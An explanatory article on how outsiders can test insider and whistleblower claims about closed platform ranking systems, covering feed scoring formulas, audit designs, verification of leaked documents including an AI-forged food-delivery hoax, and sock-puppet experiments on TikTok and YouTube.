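# Testing insider claims about closed platform ranking systems from the outside

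## Insider claims, ranking systems and what outsiders can see

A ranking system is the software that chooses which items a user of an online platform sees and in what order. Social networks, video apps, search engines, online shops and gig-work services all run one, and the companies that own them publish few details. Much of what the public believes about ranking therefore comes from insider claims, which are statements by people who have, or say they have, inside knowledge. These people include owners, current and former staff, and people who wrote documents that later leaked.

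In a BBC investigation that MyJoyOnline carried in March 2026, an engineer at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said senior managers had told him to allow more "borderline" content (harmful but legal) into feeds and had cited a falling share price as the reason. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that Facebook's formula in 2018 weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that, long before social media, American Airlines president Robert Crandall told the US Congress that the whole point of building the reservation system SABRE was to give his own flights better places on screen.

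Crandall's claim became easy to check in 1984, when the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to give their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. An outsider studying a social feed usually has only black-box access, meaning she can see the system's inputs and outputs but not its code, model or settings. The outputs also differs from user to user and from week to week. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out that ranking systems often change silently and that no record remains of what people saw. In *Do not prioritize profit over the health of TikTok and Instagram users* (2026), the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom concedes that it can hardly demonstrate how the big platforms' systems operate, and that citizens depend on employees who leak.

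Users' own impressions are poor evidence of how a platform ranks their posts. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which a TikTok account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. With swings that large, a sudden collapse in a creator's views may be due to a penalty or to normal variation.

### How a feed is assembled

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform would take too long. Narayanan says there are usually a few hundred candidates. X (2026), in the notes to its published code, describes two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that a similarity search matches to the user's past activity. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts.

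Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions on each remaining post. X lists fifteen actions, from liking, replying and lingering to blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates rest mainly on behaviour, that is, on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by an engagement weight and adds up the results:

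score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a post that users are likely to report ranks lower. Facebook's 2018 formula, which the company called "meaningful social interactions", had the same basic structure. Engineers set the weights by hand, a model estimated the probabilities, and a final adjustment reflected how close the user was to the poster.

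A post's score only partly determines whether it appears in the feed. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest. A second filter then removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and a separate module inserts advertisements. Few insiders work on all of these steps, so an engineer on the scoring team can honestly say that no penalty exists for some topic even if a later filter removes every post about it.

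### One weight, two orders

Suppose two posts compete for the top place in one user's feed. Likes have a weight of 1, replies 3 and reports −20. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of report | Score if reply weight is 3 | Score if reply weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| B: complaint about parking | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

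With a reply weight of 3, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.21 and the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.13, so the photo ranks first. Raising the reply weight alone to 10 puts the complaint first, with 0.41 to the photo's 0.28. The order flips when the weight passes about 5.7.

Someone who sees only the order can learn whether the reply weight is above or below 5.7, but not its exact value. Even that requires knowing the probabilities, which outsiders don't. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order, so "a reply is worth 10" is meaningless unless we also know what a like is worth.

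The flip can also happen without a change in any weight. If the reply weight stays at 3 but the model's estimate of the complaint's reply chance rises from 0.04 to 0.07, the complaint scores 0.22 and leads. From the outside, this looks exactly like a change of weight. Researchers call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different mechanisms produce the same visible results and no test made so far can tell them apart.

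A weight is also easy to misread. Facebook's weight of 30 multiplied the predicted chance that the next viewer would reshare a post. It did not make each existing reshare count as much as thirty likes. Platforms also adjust their weights often, Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time he wrote. An insider who left two years ago may correctly remember a number that no longer applies.

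### Five kinds of claim

An insider can claim that a rule exists, that a weight has a given size, that the company intends something, that the system has a given effect, or that something changed on a given date. How thoroughly an outsider can test a claim depends heavily on which kind it is.

A rule is an instruction of the form "if the item has this property, do that". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* mentions the complaint that Elon Musk increased his own reach on X, which could mean that X had a rule such as "if the author is Elon Musk, raise the score". If a rule exists, two items that differ only in the relevant property should consistently rank differently, whereas without the rule they should rank equally well, apart from chance. In 2010 Benjamin Edelman found such a pattern in Google Search, where Google Health came first for every health keyword he searched, although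 Google had publicly said it would never hard-code such results. Sandvig and colleagues write only of what "appear to be" hard-coded rules, rightly, since a learned model can behave almost as rigidly. Claims that something never happens are much easier to test, because one counterexample disproves them. *Our First Year* (2021) recounts how the news organisation The Markup set up a national panel of users who let its journalists monitor their feeds, and found that Facebook had broken its promise to Congress to turn off recommendations of political groups.

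An outsider can usually test the direction of a change in a ranking weight, but not its exact size. The Haugen documents indicate that Facebook cut the reshare weight from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 while the weight for comments stayed high. If so, posts that people reshare without commenting should have lost ground to posts that people argue under, rather than keeping the same relative position. Data from before and after could show such a shift, but a cut to 3 would have moved posts in the same direction as a cut to 1.5. Confirming the figure itself requires the document or the code.

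Claims about intention are the hardest to test from outside. Staff at American Airlines practised what they called "screen science": they looked for display criteria, such as nonstop service, that favoured American's own flights. A list that puts nonstop flights first looks the same whether its designer wanted to help passengers or American. Outsiders can detect a self-serving motive only when those two aims conflict. Travel agents did notice that the first flight on the screen was often an American one that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Even that could have resulted from carelessness rather than design, and it took Crandall's testimony to settle the matter.

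Outside tests are best at checking claims about a ranking system's effects, which insiders often can't judge reliably. In 2018 Facebook said it wanted to show people more from friends and family. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts, which the new formula favoured, were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Ruofan Ding, who helped to build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers like him saw each post as an ID number and had "no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself". Such an engineer can describe the system accurately and still be guessing about what it does to a teenager's feed. An outside test can compare people or accounts exposed to the ranking with similar ones that are not. If the claimed effect is real, the exposed group should see more of the content in question; otherwise, both groups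 should see about the same amount.

If an insider says a ranking change took effect on a particular date, the reach of the affected posts should jump or fall around that day, while the reach of other posts should carry on as before. The absence of a sudden change in reach counts against the claim. So does a sudden change across every kind of post, which suggests a news event or a broader alteration to the platform. However, platforms often test a change on a random fraction of users first, so two people can accurately report opposite effects in the same week.

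### Making a claim that can fail

Insider accounts often make several claims at once. The Meta engineer's account describes a change (managers relaxed a limit), a motive (the share price) and, by implication, an effect (people saw more borderline posts). The wording then changes when others retell these claims. The BBC wrote of decisions to "allow" more such content, while the summary by Bits of Freedom a few weeks later said the companies "deliberately prioritize" extreme content.

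The two verbs describe different changes to the ranking. Compared with harmless posts of equal predicted engagement, borderline posts would rank level if Meta only stopped pushing them down, and higher if Meta prioritised them. Users would see more borderline posts in both cases, so counting them cannot show which change Meta made. Meta rejected any suggestion that it would "deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain". That directly answers the claim that it prioritised these posts but barely addresses the claim that it stopped pushing them down, although a spokesperson also denied the whistleblowers' claims in general.

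To be testable, the claim "Meta pushes borderline content" needs a specified set of users, criteria for what counts as borderline, a comparison, and a result that would refute it. For example, a researcher could predict that new Instagram accounts that all watch the same videos will receive a larger share of borderline clips in the month after the change than similar accounts received in the month before. Coders who do not know which month each clip came from would label the clips. The prediction fails unless the share rises by more than the noise floor, which is the amount by which two identically treated accounts differ anyway.

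Details from the insider can improve such a test. Ding said the problematic posts he noticed on TikTok appeared only after users had been browsing for a while, so a test account that logs off after five minutes would miss them and wrongly suggest they weren't there. The test also needs records of feeds from before the change, which nobody kept for most past claims.

If the share does rise, the reason may be that creators uploaded more borderline videos that month. That would be a confounder, something other than the claimed cause that could produce the same result. Researchers deal with confounders by using a control group, a set of accounts or posts that goes through everything except the thing under test. The best way to form one is randomisation, which means letting chance decide which accounts or posts receive the treatment. For example, a user who suspects that X penalises posts with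 links could be misled by comparing her posts with and without links, because she may add links mostly to her duller posts. If she tosses a coin before each post to decide whether it gets a link, dull and lively posts will spread roughly evenly over both groups, given enough posts.

Platforms routinely run randomised experiments, called A/B tests, on their own users. Matt Motyl, a former Meta researcher, told the BBC that he ran ranking experiments on as many as hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders can randomise only their own accounts and posts and the behaviour of volunteers.

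Test results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In a simulation in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lowered the chance that users would see a given post in their feeds. A 10% reduction barely affected the post's total reach, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold because the post stopped spreading from person to person. Researchers therefore can't infer a large penalty from a large loss of reach, or rule out a small penalty because reach hasn't changed. Position in the feed, where researchers can record it, is a more direct measure of how the ranking system treated the post.

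### Where the audit designs come from

Researchers call a systematic test of this kind by an outsider an audit. The word comes from tests for discrimination rather than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial bias in housing. In some audits, trained testers of different races pose as customers. In others, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, randomly assigning each the name Emily or Lakisha. If employers respond to Emily more often, the rest of the résumé cannot explain the difference.

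Sandvig and colleagues carried the idea over to online platforms in 2014 and described five designs:

- Code audit: researchers obtain the code and examine it.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers survey users about what they saw, or collect it from them with their agreement.
- Scraping audit: a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the answers, without behaving like a user.
- Sock puppet audit: programs pose as users, usually through invented accounts, and record what the platform shows them.
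- Crowdsourced audit: paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks on the platform and hand over the results.

Sock puppets and human testers allow random assignment, as the résumé studies did. Without it, surveys and scraping can show that two groups see different things, but not easily why. Survey answers can also be wrong because people misremember or want to look good. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% when researchers compare what people report with what they did. Of the five methods, they considered crowdsourcing the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law made automated accounts legally risky.

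Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. A platform audit targets a single company that can respond to the findings, which matters when testing insider claims. After Edelman's finding was publicized, Google stopped putting its own properties first, so anyone who repeated his searches later would not have found that preference.

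The evidence also covers some kinds of system more than others. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems. Of these, 25 covered search, 12 covered advertising and only 8 covered recommendation, the part of the industry where most of the recent whistleblowers worked. Bandy found little on Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn, and judged code audits under-explored even though companies were opening more of their code.

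## Checking the source: testimony, leaked documents and forgeries

An audit can take months, so it makes sense to check first whether the source really is an insider. Reporters do most of this checking. A January 2026 hoax about food delivery shows how they do it and why AI has made it harder.

### The desperation score

On 2 January 2026, a new Reddit account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted an apparent confession. The writer said he was a software engineer about to quit a large food-delivery company, which he did not name. His main accusation was that the app gave a high "desperation score" to drivers who logged on late in the evening and immediately accepted every $3 order, then stopped showing them well-paid orders because they would work for less. *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim* (Pringle, 2026) lists further accusations, including that the company delayed ordinary deliveries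 by five to ten minutes so that paid "priority" orders would seem fast.

The Reddit post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton, founder of the tech newsletter Platformer, describes messaging the writer, who replied within nine minutes on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Newton promised to do his best to keep the man anonymous but asked for proof of his identity. The man sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the personal details covered.

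The next morning the man sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of an Uber "Behavioral Economics Division" and was marked "Confidential" on every page. Its charts, diagrams and formulas resembled those in the AI papers Newton was used to reading, and at first he believed it. Most of the paper described how the desperation score worked, but by the end it also supported every other accusation in the post. The last pages described plans to use drivers' Apple Watches to find those in distress and their phones to listen for crying.

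Newton asked whether any current or former colleagues could help him understand the paper. The man answered "Not really," said other reporters had the paper too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton then uploaded the badge image to Google's AI model Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a hidden watermark in images that Google's AI produces. According to Gemini's output, Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the man wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his account a few hours later.

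Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that real companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't write down sinister plans for exploiting people and evading regulators.

### What gave him away

The watermark test took little time, but the absence of a mark doesn't prove the picture is real, since it could come from another company's image generator. Finding the mark is not quite conclusive either, since a real employee might have used a Google tool to cover his name. Uber removed that doubt by confirming that Uber Eats badges do not exist, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, which quotes the news site The Verge.

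The Verge also ran the 586-word post through eight AI detectors and chatbots. Five rated it as likely AI-written, two classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Even if all eight had identified it as AI-written, that would have been weak evidence that the post was fake, because a frightened employee might well ask a chatbot to rewrite his post to disguise his style. That would also explain why, as Newton noticed, the post was cleanly written but the man's messages contained misspellings.

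The engineer could not suggest a single colleague to a journalist who had offered him anonymity. Engineers normally know other engineers, so this was better evidence against him than withholding his name. Many genuine sources hide their names from the public, and some hide them from reporters at first.

The paper also matched the post too closely, since a technical description of one system had no reason to cover regulatory affairs. The former engineer's point about narrow documents is stronger than his point about sinister ones, because people inside companies do sometimes write damaging things down. For example, an internal Facebook study obtained by the BBC and quoted by MyJoyOnline warned that the algorithm offered creators a "path that maximises profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

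A commenter who said he worked for DoorDash vouched for several of the claims, according to Shopifreaks' *Developer for a major food app whistle blows on Reddit*. Some readers took this as confirmation, but the commenter had already read the post, and his own job was as unproven as the poster's. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a second journalist, Alex Schultz, who had exchanged messages with the poster and says the poster was sending the paper around to reporters. Newsrooms could therefore not have confirmed the story by comparing notes, because their copies of the forgery would all have come from the same source.

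Executives at Uber and DoorDash denied the story, which proves little because a guilty company would also deny it. A quick denial proves little too. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports that DoorDash responded first, although the post never named it, and that its head of corporate affairs would have responded the same way if she had known about the forgery. Denials are useful when they are specific. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said the company had never had a driver benefit fee, one of the charges in the post, and customers could check that against their receipts.

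Exposing the man removed his post as evidence that any delivery app scores its drivers this way, but one could still be doing so.

### Eighteen pages in a few minutes

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a document highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make that few pranksters would have bothered. AI can now generate the whole document within minutes.

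An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 3,000 people send reporters tips of this kind, 300 of them are genuine, and 30% of the genuine tipsters (90 people) can supply a long technical document. If only one in 300 of the 2,700 hoaxers once forged such a document, there would have been 9 forgeries, and a tipster with a document would have had a 91% chance of being genuine (90 out of 99). If 30% of hoaxers can now produce one, there are 810 forgeries, and the chance drops to 10% (90 out of 900), the same as before the document arrived.

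The chance that the tipster is genuine could drop even further, because an employee who sends internal papers risks his job, while a hoaxer risks very little. If six in ten hoaxers send a document, receiving one lowers that chance to about 5%.

Forgery was a problem before AI. Newton recalls the fake papers about George W. Bush's National Guard service that *60 Minutes* used in 2004. In 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and mixed in fake ones. A reporter who had confirmed ten of those emails with the people who wrote them could not have assumed that an eleventh was real. Each document that an important claim depends on therefore needs its own check.

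### Real papers, disputed meaning

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook in 2021 were far easier to authenticate. *Frances Haugen*, a case study by the whistleblower support organisation AIWI, describes her as a lead product manager who spent almost two years at the company. She led a team working against election interference and became more worried after Facebook dissolved the team. After leaving in May 2021, she gave tens of thousands of pages to the *Wall Street Journal*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress.

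Facebook objected to how people interpreted the papers. Nick Clegg, its vice-president of global affairs, called the *Journal*'s reporting a "mischaracterization of our work". Antigone Davis, its head of safety, told senators that the research did not establish that Instagram causes problems such as self-harm. A spokesperson described the documents as stolen, which comes close to confirming that they are genuine because it implies they came from Facebook.

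Davis's objection deserves serious consideration because a genuine internal study can still have a weak design, and a correlation doesn't prove causation just because Facebook's own staff found it.

Facebook's spokespeople also said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had not attended high-level meetings, and had testified about matters outside her own work. These points weaken her conclusion that the company "chooses profit over safety", which is partly a claim about what executives were thinking, but they have little bearing on studies her colleagues wrote.

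The BBC's 2026 documentary *Inside the Rage Machine* drew on more than a dozen insiders, some of whom had documents. One was a TikTok safety employee whom the BBC calls Nick. Reporters spoke to him regularly over several months in 2025 and viewed the company's internal dashboard on his laptop, which is much harder to fake than a PDF. On the dashboard, a case about a politician being compared to a chicken had a higher priority than a complaint from a 16-year-old in Iraq about sexualised images of her.

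TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated", but its detailed answer was narrower. It said that dedicated teams handle child-safety cases in parallel, so one team's list does not show how the company treats them overall. That answer is compatible with everything the BBC saw on the dashboard, which showed the order in which staff reviewed complaints, not the order in which TikTok shows videos.

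Matt Motyl, a former Meta researcher, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. According to one of them, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels, Instagram's short videos, than in comments on the main Instagram feed, and hate speech was 19% more prevalent. These figures describe only the comments, so they can't show whether the ranking system caused the difference. According to another study, which deals with ranking directly, outrage produces disproportionate engagement and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". In its general denial, Meta pointed to its policies and investments in safety.

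A genuine document can also mislead by omission. Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta as a researcher for six years and left in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). In his written answers to US senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he says that after Haugen's disclosures Meta's lawyers reviewed nearly every research report he published there and had results edited. Meta disputed this and said that its lawyers never edit results. If Sattizahn is right, an authentic Meta study from 2022 may understate what the researchers found, and a harm's absence from the files is not evidence that it didn't occur.

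Sattizahn and five other current and former employees backed their account with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. A Meta spokesperson said they had "stitched together" the material to fit a false story. In principle, someone could do that using only authentic pages, so readers can judge the charge only if they see whole documents, including any that count against the employees' account.

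### Google's 14,014 attributes

The documents leaked from Google in 2024 were real, but it was hard to tell from them what the ranking system did.

Rand Fishkin, who spent many years in search-engine optimisation (SEO, getting websites to rank higher), received an email about the documents on 5 May. He explains how he checked them in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024). He spoke to the sender by video, confirmed details of the sender's work history and found that they had acquaintances in common. He then approached former Google employees. One didn't feel comfortable looking at the documents. Two others thought they looked legitimate, though their replies included the remark "I didn't have access to this code when I worked there". Many links in the documents led to internal pages that require a Google login, and the style and naming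 matched documentation that Google had published. The files were on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from 27 March to 7 May, probably by accident.

The sender, Erfan Azimi, later came forward. He ran an SEO firm and was no Google insider, so everything depended on the documents.

Google confirmed that the leaked search documents were real, as MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports, but it warned against assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information" and declined to discuss specifics. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Leak Clarification* had earlier concluded that the evidence was pointing away from Search, partly because the material looked similar to the public documentation of a Google Cloud product for storing business documents. The article also fairly objected that the former employees had vouched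 only that the material resembled internal Google documents, not that it came from the search division.

The leak ran to more than 2,500 pages and listed 14,014 attributes, which are pieces of data that Google's software can store about things like pages, sites and clicks. Some have names like "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". Google representatives had denied for years that clicks affect ranking, so many SEO practitioners felt vindicated. But The Verge, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, pointed out that the listed data could be out of date, used only for training, or collected without being used for Search. The documents also gave no weights, and ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. An attribute on the list could have a weight of 0 in a scoring formula like the one that adds up likes and replies.

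A Google executive had already confirmed under oath that Google uses clicks in ranking. US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) covers the afternoon of the US government's antitrust trial against Google when a government lawyer questioned Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president responsible for search. In the exchange, which Fishkin reproduces, Nayak agreed that a system called Navboost, dating from about 2005, helps to find and rank the results that users see. Notes of a call with Nayak, in a US Department of Justice exhibit, describe Navboost as a measure of how often users click on a document for a given query, based on the latest 13 months of data. The former Google engineer Eric Lehman called it "just a big table" of such clicks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025).

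Google does use clicks in ranking, despite its public denials. Nayak's testimony, given seven months before the leak, is better evidence of this than the leaked attribute names because he was describing what the system does, under penalty of perjury, and contradicting his employer's public statements. How much clicks affect ranking remains unknown.

The evidence on Chrome, Google's web browser, was weaker. Rappler notes that Google had denied using Chrome data to rank pages. The leaked documentation lists several measures based on Chrome views, and one entry suggests that Google uses clicks in Chrome to help choose the extra links shown beneath a site's main result. Google could do that without letting Chrome data affect which site comes first, so the entry does not contradict the denial.

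Notes within the documentation help a little. According to one, Google was phasing out that entry as of August 2023, and Fishkin infers that entries without such notes were probably still in use when the files became public. That is plausible, but it assumes engineers labelled every abandoned entry. According to another note, certain scores from human raters are "typically only populated in the evaluation pipelines", so Google may use them to test its search engine and not to rank live results. Fishkin urged readers not to treat any single entry as proof that Google ranks by it.

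### Questions for an insider

Anyone assessing an insider's claims needs to know what job the person held, because it limits what they could have seen. A former Meta engineer whom the BBC calls Tim worked on a team that reduced borderline content until the company's priorities changed. He saw directly what happened to his team's work. He also said that a senior vice-president made the decision, and that he believed this person reported to Mark Zuckerberg. That last point is a belief about the hierarchy above him, and a reporter would need someone closer to the top to confirm it.

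People often mix what they saw with what they heard. Brandon Silverman, who sold his monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, to Facebook in 2016, took part in some senior discussions and saw safety teams struggle to get a few extra staff. But he got his figure of 700 new people for Reels from a remark by another team. The figure may well be right, but a second person repeating the same remark would not be further evidence for it.

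Even direct knowledge of a ranking system is limited when the system is a learned model. ICTbusiness paraphrases Ruofan Ding, the former TikTok engineer, as saying that engineers had limited visibility over how such models promote content. An engineer can look up what data goes into the model and what it is trained to predict. But its predictions come from a huge number of learned values, none of which is a readable instruction such as "show this boy more conspiracy theories". Ding compared his work to building a car's engine while trusting another team to take care of the brakes. His testimony is good evidence of what the engineers were trying to maximise, but weaker evidence of what users ended up seeing.

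The dates of employment matter too. Ding said TikTok was trying to improve its algorithm almost weekly, so there may have been dozens of updates between his departure and the BBC's broadcast. Dates can also show whether a witness was present for the events described. The BBC's article describes Motyl as a senior researcher at Facebook from 2021 in one place, but gives the dates of his job there as 2019 to 2023 in another. The difference matters for his statements about the launch of Reels in 2020, and an employment record would resolve it.

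A specific claim is easier to test than a sweeping one. Sattizahn says that when he raised concerns about Meta's virtual-reality feed, the leadership answered that it would "use the same ranking from Instagram". Comparing the two feeds could show that he, or the leadership, was wrong. He complains that Meta is vague when it says it has "added more protections" for young people, because it gives no dates and no figures for how many people use them. But detail alone is not a sign of honesty, as the formulas in the AllocNet-T paper showed.

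A reporter can use a source's motive to decide how carefully to check a claim, but motive is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Azimi worked in an industry that profits from knowledge of Google's ranking, and he wanted to expose what he called lies, but his documents were real. Haugen became a campaigner for regulation, and Facebook had an interest in protecting its share price. Whatever the source's motive, a sworn statement deserves more trust than an unsworn one, because lying under oath is a crime and lying to a journalist usually isn't.

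Independent corroboration is stronger evidence than any of this, and the best kind comes from people who used a different method. The Markup used a panel of Facebook users to show that the company was still recommending political groups after promising Congress it would stop. Haugen's documents, described in The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), later showed that a Facebook team began investigating the "leakage" on the day the journalists published and found two causes. Servers and users' devices stored lists of recommended groups, some of them up to 48 hours old. Facebook also classed a group as political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week became eligible again.

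The panel could not have revealed the seven-day rule. The engineers were responding to the article, but they worked from internal logs the journalists had never seen, and they found the same fault. Six months later the panel was still receiving recommendations for political groups. Facebook then disputed the scale, saying these groups made up at most 0.2% of all the group recommendations the panel had received.

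## Experiments with test accounts

The Markup's panel depended on Facebook users who agreed to share their feeds. Researchers without such volunteers can use their own test accounts, called sock puppets. Unlike with real users, the researchers know everything each account has done, and they can make two accounts that differ in only one respect.

### From new account to usable data

In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tested whether TikTok orders the comments under a video differently for left-leaning and right-leaning Americans. They created 25 accounts, all posing as people aged 22 to 25. They planned to make ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning, and kept the other five without any history as controls.

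Training the accounts took two attempts. In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not end up with clearly partisan feeds. Yan and Wu then had each account type the name of a channel such as MSNBC or Fox News into the search bar, open its page and watch ten videos, and repeat this for five channels a day on three days. They paired left and right channels of the same type and roughly similar size, though some pairs were not closely matched (CNN had 6.4 million followers and Fox News 1.7 million).

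Yan and Wu then checked whether the training had worked. Without this check, identical comments could mean either that TikTok doesn't personalise comments or that it never registered the accounts as partisan. But TikTok plays a video as soon as the feed loads, so looking at the feed can change it. Their script therefore requested the feed from TikTok's servers, read the first ten video IDs and closed the connection before anything played. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and videos from its own side outnumbered those from the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts' feeds were 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, and the right-leaning accounts' feeds were 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning.

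Finally, the 17 trained accounts and the five controls opened the same videos, and a script recorded the comments in the order they appeared.

Some audits need more equipment. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used 21 Android phones because TikTok infers a user's location from the phone's GPS and network address. They faked both, and wiped each phone before adding the next week's accounts. Of 567 planned one-week runs, 323 succeeded. Losses on that scale can distort a comparison if one group loses more accounts than another.

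### How much do identical accounts differ?

Two people who type the same words into Google may see different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, notes that search engines constantly update their indexes, run A/B tests and use data centres that aren't perfectly synchronised. Google also let one search affect the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got shops in Hawaii as well as in Boston. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches. They also made all accounts search at the same moment, from neighbouring network addresses and through the same data centre.

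The researchers duplicated one account in every experiment to measure the differences that remained. The test of gender, for example, used a male account, two female accounts and one marked "other". Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so only larger differences could count as an effect of gender.

The team used the same logic with real people. It paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches each, while two fresh accounts made every search at the same time. Differences between the two fresh accounts' results gave the level of noise. The researchers attributed differences beyond that level, in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results, to personalisation. They then built accounts to find the cause, varying age, gender, browser, search history and other factors. To their surprise, only being logged in and the network address changed results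 by more than the noise.

Social feeds change more than search results do, so it is even more important there to measure how much identical accounts differ. In an invented example, identical twin accounts on a video app share 70 of their first 100 items, while an account that has liked ten borderline clips shares only 62 with its untreated control. Of the 38 items that differ, 30 would have differed anyway, so only the other 8 might be due to the likes.

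Even those 8 items may be due to chance, since one pair of twins might share 65 items and the next pair 75. If the overlap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between one twin pair and one treated pair has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7, so chance could easily produce a gap of 8. With ten separate pairs of each kind, the standard error falls to √(5²/10 + 5²/10), or about 2.2, and an average gap of 8 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

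Recording more videos per account helps much less than adding accounts. The ten twin pairs and ten treated pairs make 40 accounts, which record 4,000 items between them, but these are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. An account that happens to get a football clip in its first minute may get football all week. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = total items ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

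where m is the number of items per account and ρ measures how alike the items within one account are. If ρ is 0.1, the 4,000 items are worth about 367 independent ones. Recording ten times as many items from the same 40 accounts raises that only to about 396. The unit of analysis is therefore the account, not the video.

Overlap also shows only that two feeds differ. To test a claim that likes bring more borderline clips, someone has to label the clips and compare the share of borderline ones in each account's feed.

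### A YouTube engineer's claims

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendation system and later founded Algo Transparency, a group that monitors it. *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), a transcript from the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, records his evidence to British parliamentarians. He agreed that the system's main purpose was to keep people watching and that safety got too little attention while engagement was high. When viewers of paedophile content spent a lot of time on YouTube, he said, the algorithm tried to show them as much of it as possible. He also said that recommendations account for more than 70% of views and that such systems create filter bubbles, in which a small group sees the same disinformation over and over.

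Experiments with puppet accounts can test whether partisan viewers get partisan recommendations and whether following those recommendations leads to worse material. They can't show what YouTube's managers wanted or check the 70% figure, which depends on what human viewers click. Chaslot himself said of the algorithm that "what matters is what it does in the end," and told the committee to look at the recommended content rather than the code.

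Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test, reported in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. They then recorded each puppet's homepage and had the puppet follow the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 steps. To estimate a video's political slant, they looked at the people who had tweeted it and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed. They calculated the slant as (R − L) ÷ (R + L), which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

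On the homepage, the results supported Chaslot's account of filter bubbles. The top recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. However, about 16% of the very-left puppets' top recommendations came from the right.

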